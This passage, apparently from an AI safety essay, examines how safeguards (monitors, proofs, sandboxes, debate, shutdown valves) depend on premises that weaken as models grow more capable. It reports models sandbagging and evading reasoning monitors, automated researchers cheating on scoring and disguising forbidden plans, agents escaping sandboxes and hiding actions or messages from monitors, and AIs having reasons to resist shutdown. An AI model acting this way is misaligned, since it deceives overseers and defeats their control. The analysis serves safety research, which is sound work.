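That last possibility matters more when a model can tell that it is being tested, since it could then choose to do badly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The claim that GPT-5 couldn't do something therefore depended partly on a monitor's ability to read its reasoning. When that monitor weakens, as it did with Astra, every inability argument that relies on it also weakens, even if the model's dangerous skills haven't improved.

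The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model shows more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that scores on some of the biological tests fell slightly. The model may have become a little worse at these tasks, but he worries that models may recognize such tests and underperform on them, and a low score can't rule that out.

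METR took some comfort from Sol's open cheating, reasoning that if a model misbehaves where people can see it, OpenAI would probably also have noticed more serious tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. Taken too far, this reasoning would make good and bad behaviour equally alarming, but METR says outsiders with access to a company's internal systems could check whether training has made a model better behaved or only better at evading the monitors, which a test just before release can't settle.

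Testers can also fail because they attack badly. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini points out that image classifiers should be the easiest case for testers. Training adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, and an attacker can use the same calculation to adjust an image to increase them. Anyone who can train such a classifier can therefore attack it almost automatically, whereas people have to find the bugs in ordinary software one by one. Yet researchers kept publishing defences that had withstood only weak attacks.

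Before Carlini broke the defence by changing one character, its designers' own attack code had raised the classifier's accuracy from 92 per cent to 100 per cent on the images tested. An attack that makes its target perform better is almost certainly broken, but the designers argued that the result made sense. A red team that fails to get a dangerous result from a model should first ask whether its method would have worked on a model known to be capable of producing one.

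Language models are harder to test than image classifiers, partly because harmful output has no formal definition. Attackers also can't adjust words smoothly, as they can the colour of a pixel, so people largely search for attacks by trying whatever they can think of. Carlini accepts that text may be easier to defend than images, because there are far fewer possible inputs. But he says he could tell within two days whether a defence of an image classifier works, and he doubts that anyone knows how to do that for a language model.

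## Can a design do without premises that weaken?

These measurements would matter little if a design stayed safe however capable the system became. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about advanced AI, thinks designers should aim for such a design. His test, set out in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, is to imagine that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do harm, its design has a bug today, even if the real system is too weak to hurt anyone.

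Yudkowsky argues for the test by analogy. If NASA found that its code would make a rocket's engines explode whenever four planets lined up, the engineers would fix the fault even if no such alignment was due for a century, because it shows that the code handles some more general case wrongly. He also thinks that designers can't be confident about how powerful an AI is or how quickly it might become more powerful, so they shouldn't let its safety depend on such guesses.

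A common plan is for programmers to watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see any. This relies on the premise that the gains will come slowly enough for people to react. A design that does without such premises would have the AI notice its own new abilities and wait for a person to approve their use. It would choose only from kinds of plan that people have approved, so it would leave unfamiliar options alone. It would also never search for a way around a safeguard, because even a search that finds nothing would mean that the designers had built something that was trying to defeat them.

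Limits on the AI's power are still useful as a second line of defence. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they design the reactor so that it never should. In the same way, developers should keep an AI's computers off the internet, but design the AI as if it will get online anyway.

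Nobody knows how to build such an AI, and even an off switch is hard to get right. An AI told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. If the designers make it value having the switch, it will want the switch to exist but stay unpressed. If they make it want to be switched off whenever people want that, it has a reason to keep people from wanting it. If they make it accept being switched off, it may first build a second system to fetch the coffee. Arbital calls the general problem a major open problem.

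Designers can't run the test either, so they have to predict what an all-powerful AI would do from what they know of a weak one, which may behave well only because it is weak. A design that passes stays safe at any level of capability, but designers who wrongly believe theirs passes may find out only when the AI becomes more capable. The test is a good way to find hidden capability-relative premises, but it can't easily show that none are left.

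### How far ahead is too far?

Paul Christiano questioned how far to take the test. An AI may consist of several parts that check one another, and he thought it "pretty ambitious" to require that it stay safe even if only one part became all-knowing. He thought that whether to prepare for huge differences in power depends on how plausible they are, and he didn't expect them to arise without the AI systems that design new ones noticing. He also anticipated the objection that if a design fails when the difference is large enough, nobody should trust the real difference to be small enough. He didn't find this compelling, because designers can say fairly precisely how small the difference must be.

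Yudkowsky answered that a system should not become unsafe when one part gets too far ahead of another. He said its designers should have made it detect the gap, then limit the stronger part or shut down. He also asked what would keep the system safe if the gap did arise. Another reader thought Christiano had claimed only that this case was unlikely, not that the system would be safe in it.

The two positions are closer than they look, because an automatic shutdown also needs a definition of "too far ahead" and a measurement that the stronger part can't fool. Christiano now looks overconfident that designers can supply the definition. In the four oversight games, the effect of the same gap varied greatly by task, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing as a group. Yudkowsky's detector would face the same difficulties, and he doesn't explain how to overcome them.

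### Can the defenders keep up?

In a comment on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Rohin Shah lists several ways people might never need security against a vastly stronger opponent. For example, they might agree not to build one, or powerful AI might not pursue explicit goals.

Two of Shah's suggestions apply directly to premises that weaken. Developers could avoid creating a powerful adversary by learning to align a system slightly smarter than the last one, then using it to help align its successor, and so on. Or AI could make people more capable too, so that no optimizer gets far ahead of its overseers. Shah's optimism about both depends on gradual progress.

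Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary, but thinks this is most of the difficulty. Shah agreed that a design which doesn't depend on gradual progress would be better, other things being equal. But he thought it would take much more time and effort, which developers may not have. He also hoped that AI systems would first cause failures small enough for people to learn from.

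*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) offers a partial test of whether defenders can keep up. In the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and reward hacking. For each kind, five copies of Claude proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their results. The best methods also reduced the misbehaviour on a test the copies had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

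The AI researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven kinds of misbehaviour that the humans tackled. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150.

Another of their experiments comes closer to Shah's idea. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best brought the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 per cent. So a model can do much of the alignment of a slightly stronger one, at least by this measure. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the final score came from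 the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for.

The automated researchers needed safeguards of their own. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating. In most of these, the researcher resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep the hidden test data out of reach, and had Opus 4.8 itself check the code and look for cheating. They warn that an automated researcher more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring.

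They also worry that harder alignment failures may appear only after days of work, whereas developers can measure capability gains more quickly. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, and the gap that Shah wants to keep small would grow even if progress were gradual.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a different problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a chain in which each AI helps produce the evidence that its successor isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that the chain can fail even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. Someone has to judge what a test result implies about real-world behaviour, and people do this badly. Training for human approval then leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

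Studies by copies of one model may also share errors, just as similar monitors may miss the same misdeeds. If ten studies each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 2 per cent. In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes, but here the first sign of one could be a catastrophe. Learning from smaller failures, as Shah hopes to do, may therefore not be enough.

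The automated researchers' results don't overcome this objection, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can measure. Their study supports Shah's idea where success is easy to check, but the case for it is much weaker when the task is to judge whether a whole system is safe.

### Proofs and what they leave out

A correct proof about a system stays correct however capable the system is. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They would require even an AI that nobody understands to prove that the actions it recommends are safe. A simple program can check such a proof by confirming that each step follows from the rules, so the capability gap between the AI and the checker matters much less than the gap between an AI and its monitor.

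*Provably Safe AI*, a talk by Tegmark, gives a small example. His group automatically extracted the method that a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as Python code, and proved that it works for all numbers. Testing couldn't have established this, because there are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, as many as AES-128 has keys.

Proving that an AI won't harm anyone takes much more. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a world model that describes what the AI's actions could lead to, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks one against the other. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so it depends on the premise that the model includes every effect that matters for safety. Where feasible, designers should make the model allow for more effects than can really happen.

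Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk, estimates that one proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

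Proofs about software alone also rely on assumptions about the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an objection that a proof about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, can't guarantee how a program will perform. *Containment Verification* (2026) seeks guarantees that don't depend on what an AI wants. It acknowledges that its proof covers a simplified model of the program, not the Python code that runs, and leaves out timing, hardware and side channels (unintended routes by which information gets out).

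*Containment Verification* also describes a case in which every check passed but nothing monitored the running software. A proof can succeed because the specification applies to nothing in the model. For example, "the agent never deletes a file without permission" is true of any model in which the agent can't delete files, even if the real agent can.

An optimizer may find whatever the world model omits, just as the evolved circuit found the radio signals. A proof about code can remove the premise that nobody will find a bug in the code, but not the premise that nobody will find a route the proof doesn't cover. This still helps, because engineers can concentrate on fewer routes and put other barriers in front of them. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and they may well be right, but easier proofs don't make the world model more accurate.

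### Walls and secrets

The laws of physics don't weaken as AI improves. No AI can send a signal faster than light or compute without energy. But a developer who relies on a physical barrier also needs premises about a particular building. A metal cage blocks radio signals only if it has no significant gaps, and cables may still run through it. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that produces mobile phone signals by carefully timing its use of memory, or persuades its operators to let it out. Persuasion is harder to prevent, because a useful AI has to communicate with somebody. Even if a barrier blocks every other channel, the developer still has to assume that the AI can't manipulate the people who read its output.

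Withholding information looks more promising, but only a fresh random choice, like the roll of a die, leaves a model nothing to work out. Even unlimited computing power doesn't break a one-time pad without its random key. Most of what developers withhold from an AI is more like a fact the AI could work out. They may not tell a model that it is being tested, for example, but the model can look for clues, and a more capable model would need fewer of them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that carelessly names a file "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model.

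In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use random choices to let a weak checker verify a much stronger model's work. For example, a model might decide whether a company broke a law by combining a million small judgments, each of which a human expert could check. The method requires the verdict to be robust, meaning that changing a small share of the judgments, say 5 per cent, would not alter it. If the verdict is wrong, more than 5 per cent of the model's judgments must then be wrong too. A checker who picks 90 of them at random will miss all the wrong ones with probability at most 0.95^90, or about 1 per cent. The checker would need no more than 90 even if there were a billion judgments.

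This works only if the model settles its answers before the checker reveals which ones it will examine. Otherwise the model could make up each answer to fit the questions it gets. Cryptography is the usual way to enforce this, but Guan and colleagues prefer not to rely on it, partly because recent mathematical results from AI, still under review, cast doubt on some of its assumptions. Their checker instead saves the model's state after the model has worked out its answers, asks one question, restores the saved state, and asks the next. The model has no record of the other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to match one another. The guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power.

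In one experiment, an image classifier stood in for the expert. The checker needed a median of about 76 judgments, while doing the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million. The method saved the checker time only on computations that would have taken more than about seven million judgments to do directly.

Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere the checker doesn't erase. OpenAI's agents left one another notes on an unauthorized message board, so a capable model might well find such a place. But the premise that the model has no such place is much easier to defend than the premise that a monitor can outthink the model, because engineers can inspect the machine and seal it off.

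Robustness is a more restrictive requirement. It fails when everything depends on one detail, such as a single hidden flaw in an otherwise safe program. The method also treats the expert's judgments as correct, so it can't catch a mistake the expert also makes.

### Debate between equals

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate each other in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a long program and the other claims that one of its functions gives a wrong result. The first model defends the function step by step, and the second disputes one of the steps. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library is installed, and the judge can look that up without understanding the program.

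In debate, the judge can be much less capable than the models. Debate replaces an absolute premise, that the AI is too weak to fool the judge, with a relative one, that each debater is strong enough to expose the other. If both models improve together, the relative premise can stay true even when the absolute one would have failed.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs the two models to be equally able and one of them to be truthful. Models that collude break the second condition. Debate also works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, a condition acknowledged in the original proposal.

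A debate between two equally capable models can still fail to expose a lie. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both models can quickly run a standard test that shows it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest model says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The test shows that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest model would have to factor the number to find out which, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard. If the honest model guesses, it will probably pick a range with no factor and lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose unprompted in earlier debate experiments.

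Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover divides its argument into subclaims. The estimator only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim for further debate and earns a reward if it can show that the estimate was too high or too low.

If exactly one of four subclaims is false and neither model can identify which, the estimator gives each a 75 per cent chance of being true. It can still reject the argument as a whole, because one of the four is certain to be false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, so the estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error falls to about 6 points, and the prover gains very little.

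Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, match any dishonest prover. They measure the estimator's effort relative to the prover's, so the guarantee assumes no limit on the prover's capability. But the estimator's effort grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the two efforts are comparable only if the prover divides its argument into a few subclaims at a time.

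To win, an honest prover must also be able to answer every question its argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims affect the conclusion only slightly. For example, if two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the majority still stands even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. An argument that needs every one of a thousand delicate steps to be right is unstable, and the method rejects it even when it is true. This makes debate less useful, but rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one.

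The proof also assumes that training makes both models play the game nearly as well as they can, and that the judge is right about the final question. It allows wrong answers on a small share of questions, which could be too many if one of them is catastrophic. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers corrected it. A safety case that relied on the earlier version would have contained a premise that was false however capable the models were.

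*How to Avoid Debate* proposes removing the second model. One model proves its answer to a weak checker, a process that the method of rewinding later made more efficient. This requires either a robust computation or special mathematical structure in the source the checker consults, but not a truthful opponent. Such a method can't work for every problem, because when the answer depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to examine them all.

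### Does a later failure do more harm?

All these approaches leave some premise that a capable enough system might make false. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present an argument that safeguards which only delay failure are worse than none. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further.

The argument about AI has four premises: a serious safety failure will happen; the more powerful AI is at the first failure, the worse the result; safeguards make AI more powerful by the time it first fails; and people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people shouldn't install the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

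The problem remains even if failure isn't certain. Suppose that without a safeguard, an AI fails early and kills 10,000 people. With the safeguard, it has a one in ten chance of failing later and killing a million. The safeguard then raises the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 100,000. It would lower expected deaths only if it brought the chance of the later failure below 1 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimistic view that safety may improve faster than danger grows. They say that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes ever more precision while destruction takes very little. Longer cryptographic keys are a counterexample to the general claim, but graders and monitors have no known equivalent, so the counterexample doesn't yet support optimism about most AI safeguards.

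Another reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, saving the village makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly but still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept this example. They respond that a final catastrophe from AI isn't certain, and that if AI seems safe, it may attract more funding and bring the catastrophe forward. They may be right, but their argument now depends on how investors and developers behave, which evidence could settle.

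People might also learn from a failure and prevent the next one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safeguards make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This is their weakest answer, because it assumes that what people learn on one climb doesn't change the next.

A safeguard could instead limit the damage when something goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues object that such a safeguard may also make the timing of failures less predictable. If damage grows with the square of the time before a failure, a failure in year five does 25 units of damage. A failure that is equally likely to come in year one or year nine has the same average time, but its average damage is 41 units. They concede that handles fixed to a rock face could be a great idea, because they make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slips.

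The best reply is that the third premise depends on what developers do with the safeguard. Chalk leads to a worse fall because the climber keeps going until she falls. Developers are in her position if they treat each safeguard as permission to build more powerful systems until something breaks. They can avoid that outcome by stopping, or by installing a better safeguard, before the current one fails. They also have a reason to prefer safeguards that report each attempt they block, because a safeguard that stops small failures without reporting them removes the warnings that Shah hopes people will learn from.

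## How can a safety plan budget for weakening premises?

A developer who wants to replace a safeguard before it fails has to estimate how long it will last. The developer could adapt Lenstra and Verheul's method for choosing key sizes, which involves a similar estimate. The adaptation below is new and doesn't describe any company's practice, and its figures are invented.

### A budget for one safeguard

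The method's four inputs have counterparts for an AI safeguard: how long the safeguard must last, the margin between today's models and the capability level that would break it, the growth in model capability, and the chance that a new technique suddenly defeats it.

Suppose a monitor that reviews a coding model's work stops being reliable once a model can finish tasks that take people 64 hours. The longest tasks the best model can finish now take people 16 hours. If that time horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 64 hours after two doublings, so the monitor will stay reliable for another eight months.

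The model may be able to do more than its tests reveal. If the developer allows for a twofold elicitation gap, the model's real horizon may already be 32 hours, which leaves one doubling, or four months. Building, testing and installing a better monitor takes three months, so the developer must start that work within a month.

As a formula,

slack = T × log2(B / (E × C)) − R

where T is the doubling time, B the breaking point, C the measured capability, E the elicitation gap as a factor, and R the replacement time. The estimates of the doubling time that METR and the AI Security Institute have published give very different answers:

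| Doubling time | Time until the monitor fails | Slack | Breaking point needed to last a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 89 days | none | about 550 hours |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | 256 hours |
| 7 months | 7 months | 4 months | about 105 hours |

The last column covers a developer who needs the monitor to last for a fixed time. At four months per doubling, there are three doublings in a year, and the elicitation gap adds a fourth, so a monitor that has to last a year must withstand models 16 times as capable as today's. A safeguard built into an open-weight model has to last for as long as anyone uses the model, because the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released.

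A capability level is a better signal than a date for starting the replacement, since models may improve faster than forecast. Capability grows by a factor of about 1.7 during the three months that the replacement takes. Dividing 64 hours by 1.7 and by the twofold elicitation gap gives about 19 hours, so the work should start when a model reaches 19 hours in a test. If the developer tests only once a month, a model could pass 19 hours the day after a test, so the level drops to 16 hours, which the current model has already reached.

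The breaking point is the hardest input to estimate. A developer usually knows only the strongest model that the monitor has withstood, and a factor-of-two error in the breaking point shifts the date by four months. Measured capability can be just as uncertain. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, ran from 5 to 40 hours, a range of three doublings, which is more than the margin in the example.

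Three months may also be too little time to build a replacement. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It needed this to prepare its filters against chemical and biological weapons for more skilled attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October 2026, ahead of its target of 1 January 2027. The work still took seven and a half months, and horizons that double every four months would grow almost fourfold in that time. If the new monitor took as long, the developer in the example should have started three and a half months ago.

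The formula doesn't account for new methods, just as it didn't for ciphers, but the developer can assign them a probability. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that someone finds a trick that defeats the monitor outright, the chance over four months is about 7 per cent. Raising the breaking point doesn't lower that chance, so the developer also needs something that limits the damage if the monitor fails without warning.

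### Safeguards that fail together

Most developers would answer that they have other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. These layers help less if they fail for the same reasons.

Suppose each of five safeguards fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together one time in 100,000. Then suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the next model is so much more capable that it defeats them all. The chance of total failure is now about 5 per cent, which is 5,000 times higher. Each safeguard can still fail 10 per cent of the time, with half of its failures due to the jump in capability and half to other causes. A developer who budgets for each safeguard separately therefore can't tell the two situations apart.

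A sixth safeguard of the same kind would cut the independent figure to one in a million but leave the 5 per cent almost unchanged. A different kind of safeguard, with an even chance of surviving the jump, would halve the 5 per cent. So a developer may gain more by adding a mediocre safeguard that relies on a different premise than by adding a good one that relies on the same premise.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also warn that failures can become correlated when institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. They define a gap between what AI systems can do and people's combined ability to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap can widen while existing safeguards still have enough margin, or stay constant at an unsafe level. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the gap is only a way to organize questions. A developer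 who wants numbers has to work with one premise at a time and then check which safeguards depend on it.

One such shared premise is that a model's reasoning is readable, since monitors and tests for deliberate underperformance both rely on it. Another is that the computers everything runs on are secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. With such a flaw, a single breach of containment also makes the monitor fail.

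OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models. The safeguards would then improve along with the models they check, so it would take a stronger model to defeat them. But if the defending models come from the same training as the model they guard against, they may share its blind spots, and one flaw could affect every layer.

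Safeguards that expire together also compete for the same engineers. If one team has to replace three safeguards in turn and each takes three months, the last replacement arrives after nine months. The time budgeted for it has to include the six months before work on it begins.

### Buffers in developers' frameworks

Leading developers' safety policies already contain parts of such a budget. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them and found that they specify when to test models, typically during training and before and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development if safeguards prove insufficient.

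Early versions tied the tests to effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post on the company's first framework, notes that OpenAI promised to test at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for a sixfold increase. A safeguard has to hold for the whole interval between tests, so a developer that tests after every fourfold increase needs at least a fourfold margin in effective compute, plus any margin for elicitation or replacement.

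*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* doubted that Anthropic's longer intervals between tests were safe. In-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability that changes a model's risks might therefore emerge over a threefold increase or less, and Anthropic's tests could miss it until the model already had it. The assessment considered OpenAI's shorter interval wiser, provided the company could stick to it.

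The frameworks also need to allow for what testers miss. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argued that even the most skilled team cannot find everything that internet users will find in a model after release. He wanted developers to set lower thresholds to compensate. The twofold elicitation gap in the example makes this adjustment.

Later versions use warning levels. In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan that senior councils must review and approve. The alert starts work on a replacement, so it helps only if it comes early enough for that work to finish.

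The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and during development for one at the Critical level. A developer that has just reached High therefore has some time to prepare for Critical. In cyber capability, OpenAI had only six months to prepare, which wasn't long enough. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, a significant number of its research workloads were still paused because they didn't meet the stricter security requirements.

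Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, but doing so alters the apparent margin even though no model or safeguard has improved. Publishing the margin under both the old and new thresholds would let outsiders see the difference.

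A budget also needs a rule for what happens when the margin runs out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that version 3 of the company's policy gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Without such a commitment, the company can choose whether to act when it measures a margin of zero.

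In September 2026, OpenAI proposed stricter rules for frontier reinforcement learning runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any such run continues, though it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run when a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case.

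The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. One guideline recommends attacking the sandboxes, the closed environments where models train, with checkpoints from frontier training runs (saved versions of models still in training). This keeps the attacker's ability close to that of the model the sandbox must contain, which testing with last year's model would not do.

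A developer who pauses after a new discovery is responding to a premise that someone already doubts. An expiry level would let the developer act earlier. For the monitor in the example, the developer would start work on a replacement when a checkpoint reached 19 hours, and the safety case would expire at 32 hours, even if nobody had seen the monitor fail.

### What the pauses bought

AI developers can hold back the strongest optimizer that their training safeguards face, because it is usually their own next model. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026. Cipher designers don't have this option, because they can't stop attackers from buying faster computers.

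| Time in 2026 | What the developer held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Reported 20 July | OpenAI: internal access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that existing tests had not covered |
| July to August | OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then two weeks of reinforcement learning | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical |
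| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model reached the internet through a configuration error |
| November to January | Anthropic: the start of pre-training for its next models | A higher safety standard, not an incident |

In each of the first three cases, OpenAI learned from a failure that a margin was gone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model's persistence on long tasks gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A test of single actions would not have measured this margin. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

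The September pause gave further evidence of how small the margins had been. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents used unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with each other despite barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding it from its monitors, so the layers did not all fail together. But models that already existed could break several of them, so those barriers had no margin left even before the pause began.

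The flaws that OpenAI's agents found were fixed within eleven days. This suggests that known software flaws can be fixed quickly, and that finding them in time is harder. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the vulnerabilities they themselves had found.

Anthropic's delay is closer to what a budget would call for. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed pre-training by at least six weeks to improve the alignment of its models and the protection of their weights, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This ties the restart to whether the safeguards are ready rather than to a fixed date.

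Six weeks is a modest amount of time, though. It is about a third of a doubling at four months per doubling, and half of what the new monitor in the example needs. A pause also keeps only the premises about the developer's own models from weakening. People can still use other companies' models to look for a way past a misuse filter.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's explanation that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to push ahead without permission. A budget based on capability would not have predicted these inclinations. A developer who relies on a model's restraint has to test it again in every version, because restraint can get worse even when capability barely changes.

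### A barrier that should break first

Developers would depend less on forecasts if some barrier reliably failed before the important ones. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes deliberately building a weak barrier. The AI works inside two sandboxes, one within the other. Engineers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one just strong enough that an escape from it would start to worry them. Between the two is a button that shuts the AI down.

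The AI's main goal is to press the button, and it should do its ordinary work only if it can't. A weak AI stays inside the inner sandbox and works, while one that has become dangerously capable gets out, presses the button and stops. The button differs from an ordinary tripwire, which an AI trying to escape detection has a reason to avoid.

Each dangerous ability needs its own shutdown trigger. To guard against the AI gaining free access to the web, engineers can set up a public page that triggers the shutdown as soon as the AI visits it. To guard against manipulation, they can have the AI shut down when it solves puzzles about what other people believe, which should be easier than manipulating someone. Engineers who overlook a dangerous ability will get no warning of it unless the AI happens to trigger the shutdown by gaining another one first.

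Conitzer states what would have to be true for the scheme to guarantee safety. For every dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level at which:

- an AI can break out of the inner sandbox;
- the developers try and fully evaluate an AI between that level and the dangerous one before they try anything stronger;
- that AI immediately breaks out and presses the button;
- the developers then stop building stronger AI.

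If all these assumptions hold, nobody builds a dangerous AI, because a weaker one would have pressed the button first and the developers would have stopped. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and offers the proof mainly to show how much has to go right.

The second assumption limits how much capability can grow between models. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at a horizon of 64 hours, and the inner sandbox breaks at 16. If no model has more than four times the horizon of the one before, at least one must land between the two levels. If one model has a horizon of 15 hours and the next has 70, the developers get a dangerous system without warning. The gap between an early-warning barrier and the danger must therefore be larger than the biggest step the developers expect to take.

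The third assumption may fail even for an AI that can get out. Earlier training to finish every task could lead it to put off the shutdown until the work is done. Training could also produce a system that pursues the right goal only in tests. And an AI might waste time trying to escape, though Conitzer expects designers can make it give up soon.

People may not stop, either. After a shutdown, the developers could strengthen the inner sandbox, turn the AI back on, and repeat this until the warning comes too late. Something similar happened at OpenAI, although it wasn't using this design. The weaker barrier broke first and staff found the agents' message board, but people did not treat this as a reason to stop, and evaluations resumed.

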